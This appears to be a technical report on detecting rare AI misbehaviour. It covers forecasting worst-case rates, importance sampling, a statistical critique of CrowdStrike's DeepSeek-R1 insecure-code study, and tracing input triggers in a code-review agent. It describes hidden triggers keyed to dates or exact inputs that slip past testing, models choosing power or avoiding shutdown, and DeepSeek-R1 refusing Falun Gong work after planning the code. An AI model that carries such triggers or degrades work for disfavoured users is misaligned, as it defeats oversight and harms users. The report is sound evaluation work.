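No page in the test had an approval rate much above 0.1 per cent, but the forecast is that a million pages will include one with a rate of about 7 per cent.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, designed to obtain instructions for making it. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass. They made forecasts from small samples of the requests and compared them with the results for the rest. With 900 requests in the test and 90,000 in the simulated deployment, 86 per cent of the forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of ten of the true value.

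They also forecast the share of inputs whose rate exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of n requests once. That chance is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_x), and it can be high even if no single request is risky. For example, 100,000 requests with a rate of 0.00001 each have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

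For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The curve's shape depends mainly on ordinary inputs, whereas they fitted the straight line to only the most extreme ones. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
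|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: highest rate | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful instructions: share of inputs above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one case, from 1,000 test inputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest rate | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of inputs above 50 per cent | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The straight line did better throughout, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Across all test sizes from 100 to 1,000 requests, 72 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been far off. The straight line underestimated the highest rate 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal fit. An underestimate may lead a company to release an unsafe model.

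The experiment on misaligned choices is closer to a test of irrelevant details. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions with an option such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. The questions stayed the same across prompts, though an assistant's job could sometimes be a good reason for a different answer.

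Jones and colleagues also tried the method without token probabilities. They sent each of 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 times, or 500 times for substances where few requests had produced any harmful answer, and searched the answers for a keyword. The highest rates often still fell near a straight line, and the average error for the highest rate was 0.17 orders of magnitude. But this tested only fairly common failures, because 100 repeats are too few to measure a rate far below 1 per cent. With 5,000 runs, the tester of the code-review agent could test only 50 pages 100 times each.

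The researchers list several weaknesses. A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which inputs are in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the points follow a straight line. The forecasts have no margins of error. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and the requests in both came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask over time.

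### Why a forecast can be far too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the errors of this forecast mathematically. Noise usually makes the forecast too high when the line uses only ten scores. If the true relationship is curved, that can push the forecast either way. The forecast can be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of input that is riskier than the rest, because the line then describes only the ordinary inputs.

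In one constructed example, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3 per cent of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one, so the forecast based on the test missed the prompts that mattered most.

The same error appeared with prompts that nobody had designed to cause it. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for another 2,050 prompts. This behaviour is narrow, but the result shows that a forecast can fail on natural inputs even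 when the deployment is only about eight times the size of the test.

To make the forecast more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its highest rates follow a straight line. In the password example, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A developer can do this, but a company testing a finished model usually cannot, and the retrained model would no longer be the one it set out to test.

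### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the test, then corrects for this by weighting each case by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a competitor's name appears in one real request out of 1,000, and the tester puts it in 500 of 1,000 test pages. The name is then 500 times as common in the test, so each approval of a page with the name has a weight of 1/500. If the agent approves 10 of these pages, they contribute 10 × 1/500 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00002, to the estimated behaviour rate. A random sample of 1,000 real requests would probably have contained the name only once or twice.

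The competitor's name was a guess, and a wrong guess would not have helped. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used automated searches to find inputs that produce a rare output. They estimated how often random inputs would make tiny models, with one to four layers, choose a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text.

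They also tried a method that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of searching for inputs. The method records the activations for each input, splits them into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand inputs then give a million artificial combinations, some of which may produce the rare token.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared these methods on the same models. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no input that produced the token, so their estimate was zero. Recombining activations avoided this but tended to overestimate the probability, because the two parts are not independent.

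Their own method divides a rare event into several more common ones. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes small random changes to them, and repeats both steps until some produce it. If one in ten is kept in each of five rounds, the estimate is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, but their errors varied more from token to token. A tester who would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger might therefore prefer the older method.

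Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the same step-by-step idea to commercial models, using only prompts and answers. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write extremely long answers. Their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the estimates do not measure how often this happens in real use. The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, as answer length does. The code-review agent either approves or rejects, so the tester would need its token probabilities to see which pages come closest to approval.

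The same technique works on outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shifted a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how much less likely it was in the original model. If 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful and each is 1,000 times less likely in the original, the estimated rate of harmful answers in the original is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 0.0001. With 500 runs of the original model, a tester would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer. The researchers matched the results of ordinary sampling with between a tenth and a twentieth of the runs. Their method requires the model's weights, and they have not tested it on models that reason before answering.

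They also sent each of 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always used the most likely token, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 random runs. Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter at such low rates. A judge that wrongly calls one answer in 10,000 harmful would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63 per cent of requests even if the tested model had never given any.

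### Smooth spreads and all-or-nothing rules

These methods work best when the rates for different inputs form a smooth spread, so that many slightly risky inputs can be used to predict a few very risky ones. An input-keyed rule by definition has no such spread, so the forecast would have no slightly risky inputs to extrapolate from. No study in this report has tested the forecast on a model with such a rule.

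Two agents might each approve about one flawed change in 100,000. One has the smooth spread from the earlier example. The other follows a rule under which one page in 100,000 always passes and the rest almost never do. The tester measures the token probabilities on 1,000 random pages and uses them to forecast the highest approval rate among a million pages.

| | Smooth spread | Input-keyed rule |
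|---|---|---|
| Chance of an approval in 1,000 ordinary runs | About 1% | About 1% |
| Highest approval rate measured on 1,000 pages | About 0.001 | Almost always near 0 |
| Forecast for the highest rate among a million pages | About 0.07 | Almost always near 0 |
| True highest rate among a million pages | About 0.07 | 1 |

Counting approvals would probably find none in either case. With the smooth spread, the tester can still see the risk in the token probabilities. With the input-keyed rule, they reveal it only if a page in the test happens to trigger the rule, and an ordinary run on that page would have shown the approval too. The tester therefore still needs about 300,000 different pages for a 95 per cent chance of finding one that triggers it. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecast based on common inputs can predict the rates of rare ones if the two are unrelated. Searching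 for a triggering page does no better, because a page that nearly satisfies the rule is no more likely to be approved than any other. Wu and Hilton give an example in which such a search fails, based on SHA-256, a function that turns text into a random-looking number.

A real agent following the rule about remainders might sometimes miscalculate, giving every page a small chance of approval, say 0.0001. Measuring that chance would show that the agent can approve a flaw it recognises. But the forecast would still fail, because a line fitted to ten nearly equal rates would predict hardly any increase.

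There is good evidence for smooth spreads in ordinary models. When Angell and colleagues reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing their meaning, the chance of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the rewording most likely to produce one. Many rates lay between these extremes, and forecasts based on 30 per cent of the rewordings predicted the highest rates among the rest well. That test was fairly easy, however, because the rewordings were split at random, so both groups contained rewordings of the same request.

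Claude Haiku 4.5 denied a correct sum in all 20 runs of one wording and in none of the 20 runs of another. If the true rate for the second wording were 10 per cent, there would be a 12 per cent chance of seeing no denials, so 20 runs cannot distinguish a rate near 0 from a merely low one. A tester also cannot assume that a very low rate is always accidental, because *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models can take an action at a very low rate when instructed to.

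Methods that examine the model's internal workings might eventually help with all-or-nothing rules. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes ways to estimate the risk of rare bad behaviour without running the model on concrete bad inputs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues for this approach with the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. But Wu and Hilton's benchmark so far covers only models with up to four layers.

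If the code-review agent's token probabilities are available and it gives its verdict without reasoning, the tester can check the forecast within the main sample of 3,000 pages. The tester fits the line to 300 randomly chosen pages, compares its prediction with the highest rate among the other 2,700, and repeats this with other random splits. It is best to keep all the variants of one flawed change in the same group, since otherwise the forecast will look better than it is. If the predictions are consistently too low, the tester should not rely on the line for larger numbers. If they are accurate, a forecast for 30,000 pages is reasonable for the kinds of page in the sample, but a page unlike those might still trigger a rule.

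## When the behaviour rate differs between variants

A behaviour that appears in a fifth of all runs is easy to observe, but showing that its rate really differs between variants is harder, because a tester who compares many variants will find some large differences by chance. A study of DeepSeek-R1 publishes enough figures to show how to check such a result.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

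*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant details make DeepSeek's model write less secure code. It used 50 programming tasks from ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The plain system prompt told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added a context ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by the Falun Gong"), or both. Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that China bans. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 runs per model. CrowdStrike ran the open model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

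Another language model graded the code. With the plain prompt, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent; it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent of the baseline. If the rise is real, the added words made vulnerable code more likely but did not always produce it, because most answers were secure with those words and some were vulnerable without them.

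DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. When it refused, the model would plan the code in detail in its reasoning, then answer only that it could not help.

For comparison, CrowdStrike presents two Western open models, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters, and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. For the Western models, CrowdStrike reports how often they wrote vulnerable code with the plain prompt, but not with the added phrases. Readers therefore cannot tell whether mentioning an industrial control system in Tibet makes the Western models write worse code too.

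CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result, but doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught the model to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's work, which mentions other possibilities, including deliberate sabotage and poorer training code from regions such as Tibet. All these explanations assume that the difference in rates is real.

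### Could chance explain the difference?

CrowdStrike writes that several phrases caused statistically significant deviations, but it does not name its test or publish the counts. This report's calculations below use CrowdStrike's published percentages and treat the 250 runs under each prompt (50 tasks × 5 repeats) as independent.

The usual test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance:

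z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2m(1 − m)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, m is their average and n is the number of runs in each group. For 19 and 27.2 per cent with 250 runs each, z is 0.082/0.0377, or about 2.2. If the phrase had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers customarily call a result significant if its p-value is below 5 per cent. Much of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, which was also estimated from only 250 runs. If CrowdStrike knew the baseline exactly, z would be about 3.3 and the p-value about 0.001.

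But CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons with the plain prompt. At a limit of 5 per cent, 120 comparisons produce six false alarms on average if no phrase has an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of comparisons. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual comparisons, so the correction keeps it at or below 5 per cent. Each p-value then has to be below 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, which requires a z of about 3.5. The Tibet result does not reach that threshold, even if the baseline is treated as exactly known.

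If every prompt had a true rate of 19 per cent, the highest of 120 measured rates would typically be about 25 per cent. The chance of at least one reaching 27.2 per cent would be roughly one in nine.

The phrase may still have had an effect, because the study was too small for each comparison to be reliable on its own. If the true rates were 19 and 27.2 per cent, a comparison with 250 runs in each group would pass the ordinary limit 59 per cent of the time and the corrected limit only 9 per cent.

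### A comparison that changes two details

The headline comparison adds both an industrial control system and Tibet to the prompt. The Washington Post reported a rate of 22.8 per cent for industrial control systems when no group was named. If that figure comes from the same runs, which is not stated in either account, the industrial control system alone accounts for nearly half of the rise, and adding Tibet accounts for the other 4.4 points. With 250 runs in each group, a difference of 4.4 points gives a z of only about 1.1. The best control would be an industrial control system "based in the USA", which has the same form and nearly the same length. CrowdStrike tested phrases like this but has not published their rates.

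In the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) objects that CrowdStrike may have chosen its most extreme results to report. The company gives a figure for Tibet combined with industrial control systems, but none for Tibet alone, Taiwan or Hong Kong. Uren assumes that the unreported results were less bad.

CrowdStrike partly answers this on its page. It lists the phrases, naming the organisations only by type, and reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code. The similar pattern in the distilled model also helps, although that model learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and so isn't independent evidence. A table of all 121 rates would settle the question. CrowdStrike sells security products and may benefit from alarming results about AI coding tools, which is another reason to want the table.

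### Pooling conditions and pairing by task

The existing data could support a much stronger test. CrowdStrike's list appears to combine 12 contexts with 9 places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each, and to add 13 named organisations on their own, for a total of 121 prompts. Each place or group would then have 12 prompts and 3,000 runs. Comparing the 3,000 runs that mention Tibet with the 3,000 that mention no place or group would test the effect of Tibet itself instead of one combination of place and context. Testing every place and group this way takes only eight comparisons, and a difference of about 3 points would pass the corrected limit. However, pooling would shrink an effect confined to industrial control systems to less than 1 point.

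Every prompt used the same 50 tasks, so pairing by task could also remove the differences in difficulty between them. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), which studies how surrounding code affects the security of what a model writes, measures the effect within each task:

Δ(s, t) = SecRate(s, t) − SecRate(Local-only, t)

SecRate is the share of runs that produce a secure solution to task t, and s is a method of choosing which other code to show the model. "Local-only" means the model sees only the file it has to complete. *A.S.E 2.0* warns that differences based on three runs per task still contain sampling noise.

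If differences between tasks accounted for half of the variation in CrowdStrike's results, and the phrase affected all tasks about equally, pairing the results by task would raise z from 2.2 to about 3.1. The result would pass the corrected limit if those differences accounted for more than about 62 per cent of the variation.

Results for each task would also show how widely the effect is spread. The rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable answers. They could come from 20 tasks with one extra each, or from four tasks that went from no vulnerable answers to five out of five. In the second case, the study would be weak evidence of how the phrase affects other tasks.

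### Refusals and grading errors

Refusals make it unclear which runs to count. Suppose a model refuses 112 of 250 requests and writes vulnerable code for 38. The vulnerability rate is 15 per cent of all runs but 28 per cent of the 138 answers. Dividing by all runs treats refusals as safe code, while dividing by answers leaves out the refused requests, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. It is better to report refusals, vulnerable code and secure code separately for every variant.

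Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports a flaw rate of 42.1 per cent and a refusal rate of 61 per cent for the militant group Islamic State. If this prompt had 250 runs, the flaw rate probably leaves out the refusals, because no whole number out of 250 gives 42.1 per cent. Islamic State is a poor example of an irrelevant detail, because a model has good reason to refuse to help it.

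The Falun Gong refusals are stronger evidence than the vulnerable code. According to the report quoted by Slashdot, DeepSeek refused outright only for Falun Gong and Islamic State. With 250 runs in each group, a rise in the refusal rate from about 0 to 45 per cent gives a z of about 12, far beyond the corrected limit.

An automated judge adds its own errors. To check its judge, CrowdStrike had a person grade 85 randomly chosen answers. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. The F1 score combines the share of vulnerable answers that the judge flagged with the share of flagged answers that were vulnerable.

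Let Se be the share of vulnerable answers that a judge catches, and Sp the share of sound answers that it passes. A true rate p then appears as

measured rate = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

and a true difference between two variants appears as

measured difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. An imperfect judge therefore shrinks the measured difference if its error rates are the same in both groups.

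CrowdStrike does not say how many of the judge's errors were false alarms, but its accuracy and F1 score limit the possibilities. An accuracy of 91 per cent on 85 answers means 8 errors. With 8 errors, an F1 score of 0.89 means that the judge correctly flagged about 32 answers. The table applies these numbers to the main comparison.

| How the 8 errors divide | True baseline rate | True rate for the Tibet prompt | True difference |
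|---|---|---|---|
| 8 false alarms | 5% | 14% | 9.7 points |
| 4 false alarms, 4 missed flaws | 13% | 24% | 10.2 points |
| 8 missed flaws | 24% | 34% | 10.3 points |

The difference is about 10 points in every row, while the baseline could be anywhere from 5 to 24 per cent. These figures are rough because 85 answers is a small sample. More than a third of those answers were vulnerable, a much higher share than with the plain prompt, perhaps because the sample included weaker models. Even so, grading errors increase the number of runs needed to detect the difference reliably. A tester would need about 410 runs per group at the measured rates, compared with about 220 with a perfect judge and the rates in the middle row.

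A judge can also create a difference if the detail under test affects its verdicts. If it wrongly flagged an extra 10 per cent of secure code whenever the code mentioned Tibet, the measured rate would rise by about 8 points even though the code was no less secure. CrowdStrike does not state whether its judge saw the added phrases. A tester should hide the system prompt from the judge, remove revealing names from comments in the code, and have a person check answers from both groups.

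Running the code avoids most of these problems. *A.S.E 2.0* builds each solution, runs functional tests and attacks it with a known exploit, although a failed exploit does not rule out other flaws. The code-review agent is even easier to grade because it either approves or rejects a change.

### A failed attempt to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes an independent attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. The test used two of the prominent trigger phrases and a control phrase on 20 tasks, with five runs each and a judge that graded from 1 to 5. The post reports no noticeable difference between the phrases. Yes-or-no questions about particular flaws gave the same result, as did 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that grades code by static analysis, which checks for flaws without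 running the code.

These results are weak evidence against CrowdStrike's. A test has only a 28 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent with 100 runs per phrase, and about a 64 per cent chance with 282.

The baseline was also much higher in the first experiment, where the judge marked about 85 per cent of the control answers as vulnerable. From that baseline, the same proportional increase in the odds would raise the rate only to 90 per cent, and detecting that change takes about 680 runs per group. gersonkroiz suggests that the tasks may have been too hard or the judge's instructions poor. A commenter who read the answers agreed with the judge that the code was very insecure.

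Other work confirms that the baseline depends heavily on the tasks. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) found vulnerability rates above 56 per cent in all eight models it tested, on tasks with features such as ambiguous requirements. A proper replication would need CrowdStrike's tasks and judge instructions, which its page does not include.

### Nominating details on one half of the tasks and confirming them on the other

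A tester can search widely and still avoid a severe correction by dividing the work into two stages:

1. Before the test, split the tasks into two halves at random, keeping all variants of a task in the same half.
2. Run every variant on the first half and nominate the details with the largest differences.
3. Write down the nominated details, the planned comparisons and the number of runs.
4. Run only those details and the baseline on the second half, and use only these results to judge whether each detail has an effect and how large it is.

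Part of a nominated detail's lead was probably luck, so the difference will usually be smaller in the second half.

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, each group (or "arm") in the second half needs about

n = (a + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs. The value of a depends on the number of planned comparisons. It is 1.96 for one comparison, 2.81 for ten and 3.53 for 120.

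| True rates in the two groups | One planned comparison | Ten | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | 410 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 19% and 23.1% | 1,550 | 2,630 | 3,770 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 | 6,480 | 9,300 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes nearly four times as many runs, so it is wise to plan for a smaller effect than the first half suggests. The last row could describe the code-review agent's approval rates with two page layouts.

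Giving each of CrowdStrike's 121 prompts 1,000 runs would take 121,000 runs. A first stage that runs each prompt five times on each of 25 tasks takes 15,125. Suppose one phrase raises the rate from 19 to 27.2 per cent and the others have no effect. That phrase has only about a 40 per cent chance of ranking first in this stage, but about an 80 per cent chance of being in the top ten. A second stage to confirm the top ten takes 7,700 runs, including the baseline, which brings the total to about 22,800, fewer than CrowdStrike used. The phrase has about a 64 per cent chance of passing both stages.

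CrowdStrike could also split its existing data, but each half would have only 125 runs per prompt. Even if CrowdStrike picked the right phrase from the first half, the second half would confirm the choice only about a third of the time.

These calculations assume independent runs, so the second stage should use as many different tasks as possible.

### Using the same random draws for both inputs

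A tester who controls the sampling can sometimes reduce the noise instead of adding runs. Software can choose each token by the Gumbel-max method, which adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its probability under the model. The tester can save the random numbers from one run and reuse them for a variant. If the variant leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the answer will be the same.

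Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show how much this helps. For two outcomes R₁ and R₂, scored 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise,

variance of R₁ − R₂ with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of R₁ and R₂ with shared draws

The covariance is positive if the same draws tend to produce the behaviour in both runs. Suppose the code-review agent gives its verdict in one token, and approves one page 3 per cent of the time and its variant 5 per cent of the time. With separate draws, the verdicts differ in 7.7 per cent of pairs, and either page may be the one approved. With shared draws, the verdicts differ in only 2 per cent of pairs, and the agent always approves the variant in those pairs. Shared draws therefore give the same precision with about a quarter as many pairs. Corvelo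 Benz and colleagues point out, though, that in this simple case a tester who can see the probabilities can compare them without drawing anything.

The savings are less certain for longer answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models on the same prompt, rather than one model on two variants. On multiple-choice computer science questions, sharing the draws reduced the number of samples needed by 40 per cent for two small Llama models and by up to 75 per cent for very similar models. On mathematics and programming problems, sharing the draws helped only when the models were very similar, such as a model and a compressed copy of it. Changing one ticket number may alter the probabilities even less than compression does, but these experiments did not test that.

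Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) study a situation closer to the tester's in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Their method works out what one model would have written if its prompt, or a token in its answer, had been different. It saves the state of the random number generator at each token and restores it for the second answer. When they fed part of an earlier answer back to the model, reusing the same random seed was not enough, because the random draws no longer lined up with the same tokens.

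Long answers may still diverge when the draws are shared. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) replayed the same random numbers after changing the model itself. In one case, they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome and had it continue unrelated Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The edit distance, which measures how much two texts differ, was still 10 to 15 per cent. They attribute this to small differences between tokens, which accumulate quickly. Sharing draws may therefore help little when an agent writes a page of reasoning before its verdict. A tester can check this with a pilot sample of pairs, if the behaviour is common enough to appear in it. If the two outcomes are uncorrelated, sharing the draws will not reduce the number of runs needed.

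## When one bad run has been found

Explaining a bad run takes far fewer runs than finding one. If the agent approves one page in 10,000, a tester may need 30,000 inputs to find an approved page. The tester can then start every further run from that page and look for the changes that make the agent reject it, which takes 120 runs in the example below.

### Saving and replaying the run

The tester first saves everything that could affect the outcome: the complete text the model received, the results of any tools the agent called, and the serving settings. These settings include the model version, the temperature and, where available, the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, borrows this rule from tools that record and replay ordinary programs. Shah observes that a local model handling one request at a time replays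 exactly with a fixed seed. If such a replay gives a different answer, the tester probably failed to save something.

The tester then replays the unchanged input 20 times with fresh random draws. If sampling randomness alone gives every page a 0.01 per cent chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in 20 replays is about 0.2 per cent. If a detail of the input always triggers approval, all 20 replays would end in approval.

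Results in between are also possible, because a page found through an approval is not a typical page. Pages with high approval rates are more likely to turn up this way, in proportion to p_x. The average approval rate on replay is therefore the average of p_x² divided by p, which equals

p + s(1 − p)

where s is the share of the variation that lies between inputs. For rare behaviour, this is almost exactly s. Replaying several found cases can therefore estimate s even when repeats of randomly chosen inputs would show no approvals at all.

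Twenty replays give only a rough estimate for a single page. If none ends in approval, the page's approval rate could be as high as 14 per cent, and if all do, it could be as low as 86 per cent. A page with a 5 per cent rate, 500 times the average, would produce no approvals in 20 replays about a third of the time. Running another 280 replays takes little work and would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one approval if the page's rate is 1 per cent.

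### Halving the fields

Suppose the agent approves the page every time, and the page has 16 fields the tester can change. The tester first changes the values of all 16 at once. If the agent still approves the page, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the wording or in a flaw the agent cannot recognise. If the agent now rejects the page, at least one of the fields matters.

The tester then changes half of the fields. If one field is responsible, the approval disappears only when that field is in the changed half. The tester repeats this with the half that contains the field, narrowing the candidates to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 over four rounds.

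Programmers call this kind of search delta debugging. Zeller automated it in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* and applied it to a crash in the Mozilla browser. Zeller's program reduced 95 user actions to the 3 that mattered and 896 lines of a web page to the one line that caused the crash, using 139 test runs. *DDOR* (2026) applies the method to language models that refuse harmless requests. When a model refused a question about writing a misleading email for security training, *DDOR* traced the refusal to the words "create misleading".

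A language model may behave differently when given the same page again, whereas a browser that crashes on a page will usually crash on it again. If the agent approves the original page in only half of the replays, five runs of a variant that still contains the cause may all end in rejection by chance. Over four rounds, the tester has up to a 12 per cent chance of following the wrong half. Eight runs per variant reduce this to below 2 per cent. Each run should use different new values, in case one of them also causes an approval.

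### What each explanation predicts

Once the tester knows which field is responsible, the last step is to try values close to the original, such as the next day, the next year or the next ticket number. The table shows what to expect under each of the five explanations when the overall rate of the behaviour is 0.01 per cent.

| Explanation | 20 unchanged replays | Changing groups of fields | Near neighbours of the responsible value |
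|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Approval every time, or as often as the trigger works | Approval stops only when the triggering detail changes | Approval usually continues for similar values, such as the next year |
| Graded influence | Usually no approvals, because the rate is still low | The rate shifts, but too little to see in a few runs | Similar values usually have similar effects |
| Input-keyed rule | Approval every time | Approval stops when any field the rule reads changes | Approval almost always stops, even for the next number |
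| General sensitivity | Approval often, but perhaps not every time | Any edit may stop it, including a paraphrase | No clear pattern |
| Sampling randomness | Almost never an approval | Nothing to trace | Nothing to trace |

The tester cannot tell from the replays whether the bad run came from sampling randomness alone or whether a detail of the input also made it slightly more likely. A detail that triples the approval rate raises it only from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent, so the tester would have to compare rates over a very large number of runs to detect the effect.

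A fixed trigger can also be a single exact value, in which case nearby values will not lead to approval, just as under an input-keyed rule. To tell the two apart, the tester can copy the value into other flawed pages. A fixed trigger should lead to approval there too, while a rule that also depends on other fields almost never will. If a rule depends only on the ticket number, the number will also work on every page, and the tester has to try many more numbers to find the pattern. Under the rule about remainders, for example, 4822 and 4872 lead to approval but 4823 does not.

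### An example with a mistyped year

Suppose the agent approves a flawed change on a page dated 14 January 2027. The page's author mistyped the year, which happens on one page in 10,000. The agent approves the change in all 20 replays, so neither sampling randomness nor a weak, graded influence explains the approval.

The tester next rewords the description while keeping all 16 fields, and the agent approves the page in all five runs. This is evidence against both general sensitivity and a rule based on the whole text. When the tester changes all 16 fields and leaves the wording alone, the agent rejects the page in all five runs. The tester then starts halving the set of changed fields.

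| Round | Fields still in question | Approvals after changing the first half | Approvals after changing the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 11–12 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Field 11 is the date. The tester tries eight other dates, five times each. The agent approves the page for all four dates in 2027 or later and rejects it for all four in 2026 or earlier. It also approves ten other flawed changes when the tester dates them 14 January 2027. An input-keyed rule would almost never produce so many approvals on new dates and pages, so the best explanation is a fixed trigger that covers every date after 2026.

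The result also raises the estimate of the risk. In the test, the agent approved only one flawed change in 10,000, because very few of the dates were in 2027. If the pattern holds, it will approve every flawed change from 1 January 2027 onward.

### When several fields each stop the behaviour

Sometimes the approval disappears whichever half the tester changes. This happens if a trigger needs two details together, such as a date in 2027 and a two-column layout, or if an input-keyed rule depends on both the author's name and the ticket number. Simple halving cannot continue then because neither half contains the whole cause.

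Zeller's algorithm divides the input into smaller groups and removes one group at a time. If the failure still occurs without a group, the algorithm discards that group. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear. In Zeller's example, the failure occurs only when three particular elements out of eight are present together, and the algorithm takes 19 tests to isolate them. The tester of the code-review agent has only 16 fields to check, so they can change each one separately, which takes 80 runs at five per field.

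Testing slightly different inputs then helps show what kind of cause it is. If the model still approves with another 2027 date, and also with another two-column layout, the trigger is likely the combination of a 2027 date and a two-column layout. If even the smallest change to either field stops the approval, a rule tied to that exact input becomes more likely.

In the opposite case, changing all 16 fields stops the approval, but changing either half alone does not. Each half then contains something enough to cause the approval. The tester should start from the page with all 16 new values and restore the original values in groups to see which bring the approval back.

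### Replays that are not exact

A replay can differ from the original run even when the tester sends the same request, for example because the chat template inserts the current date. With an open model such as Llama 3.2, the tester can override this date, as Meta confirms in *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

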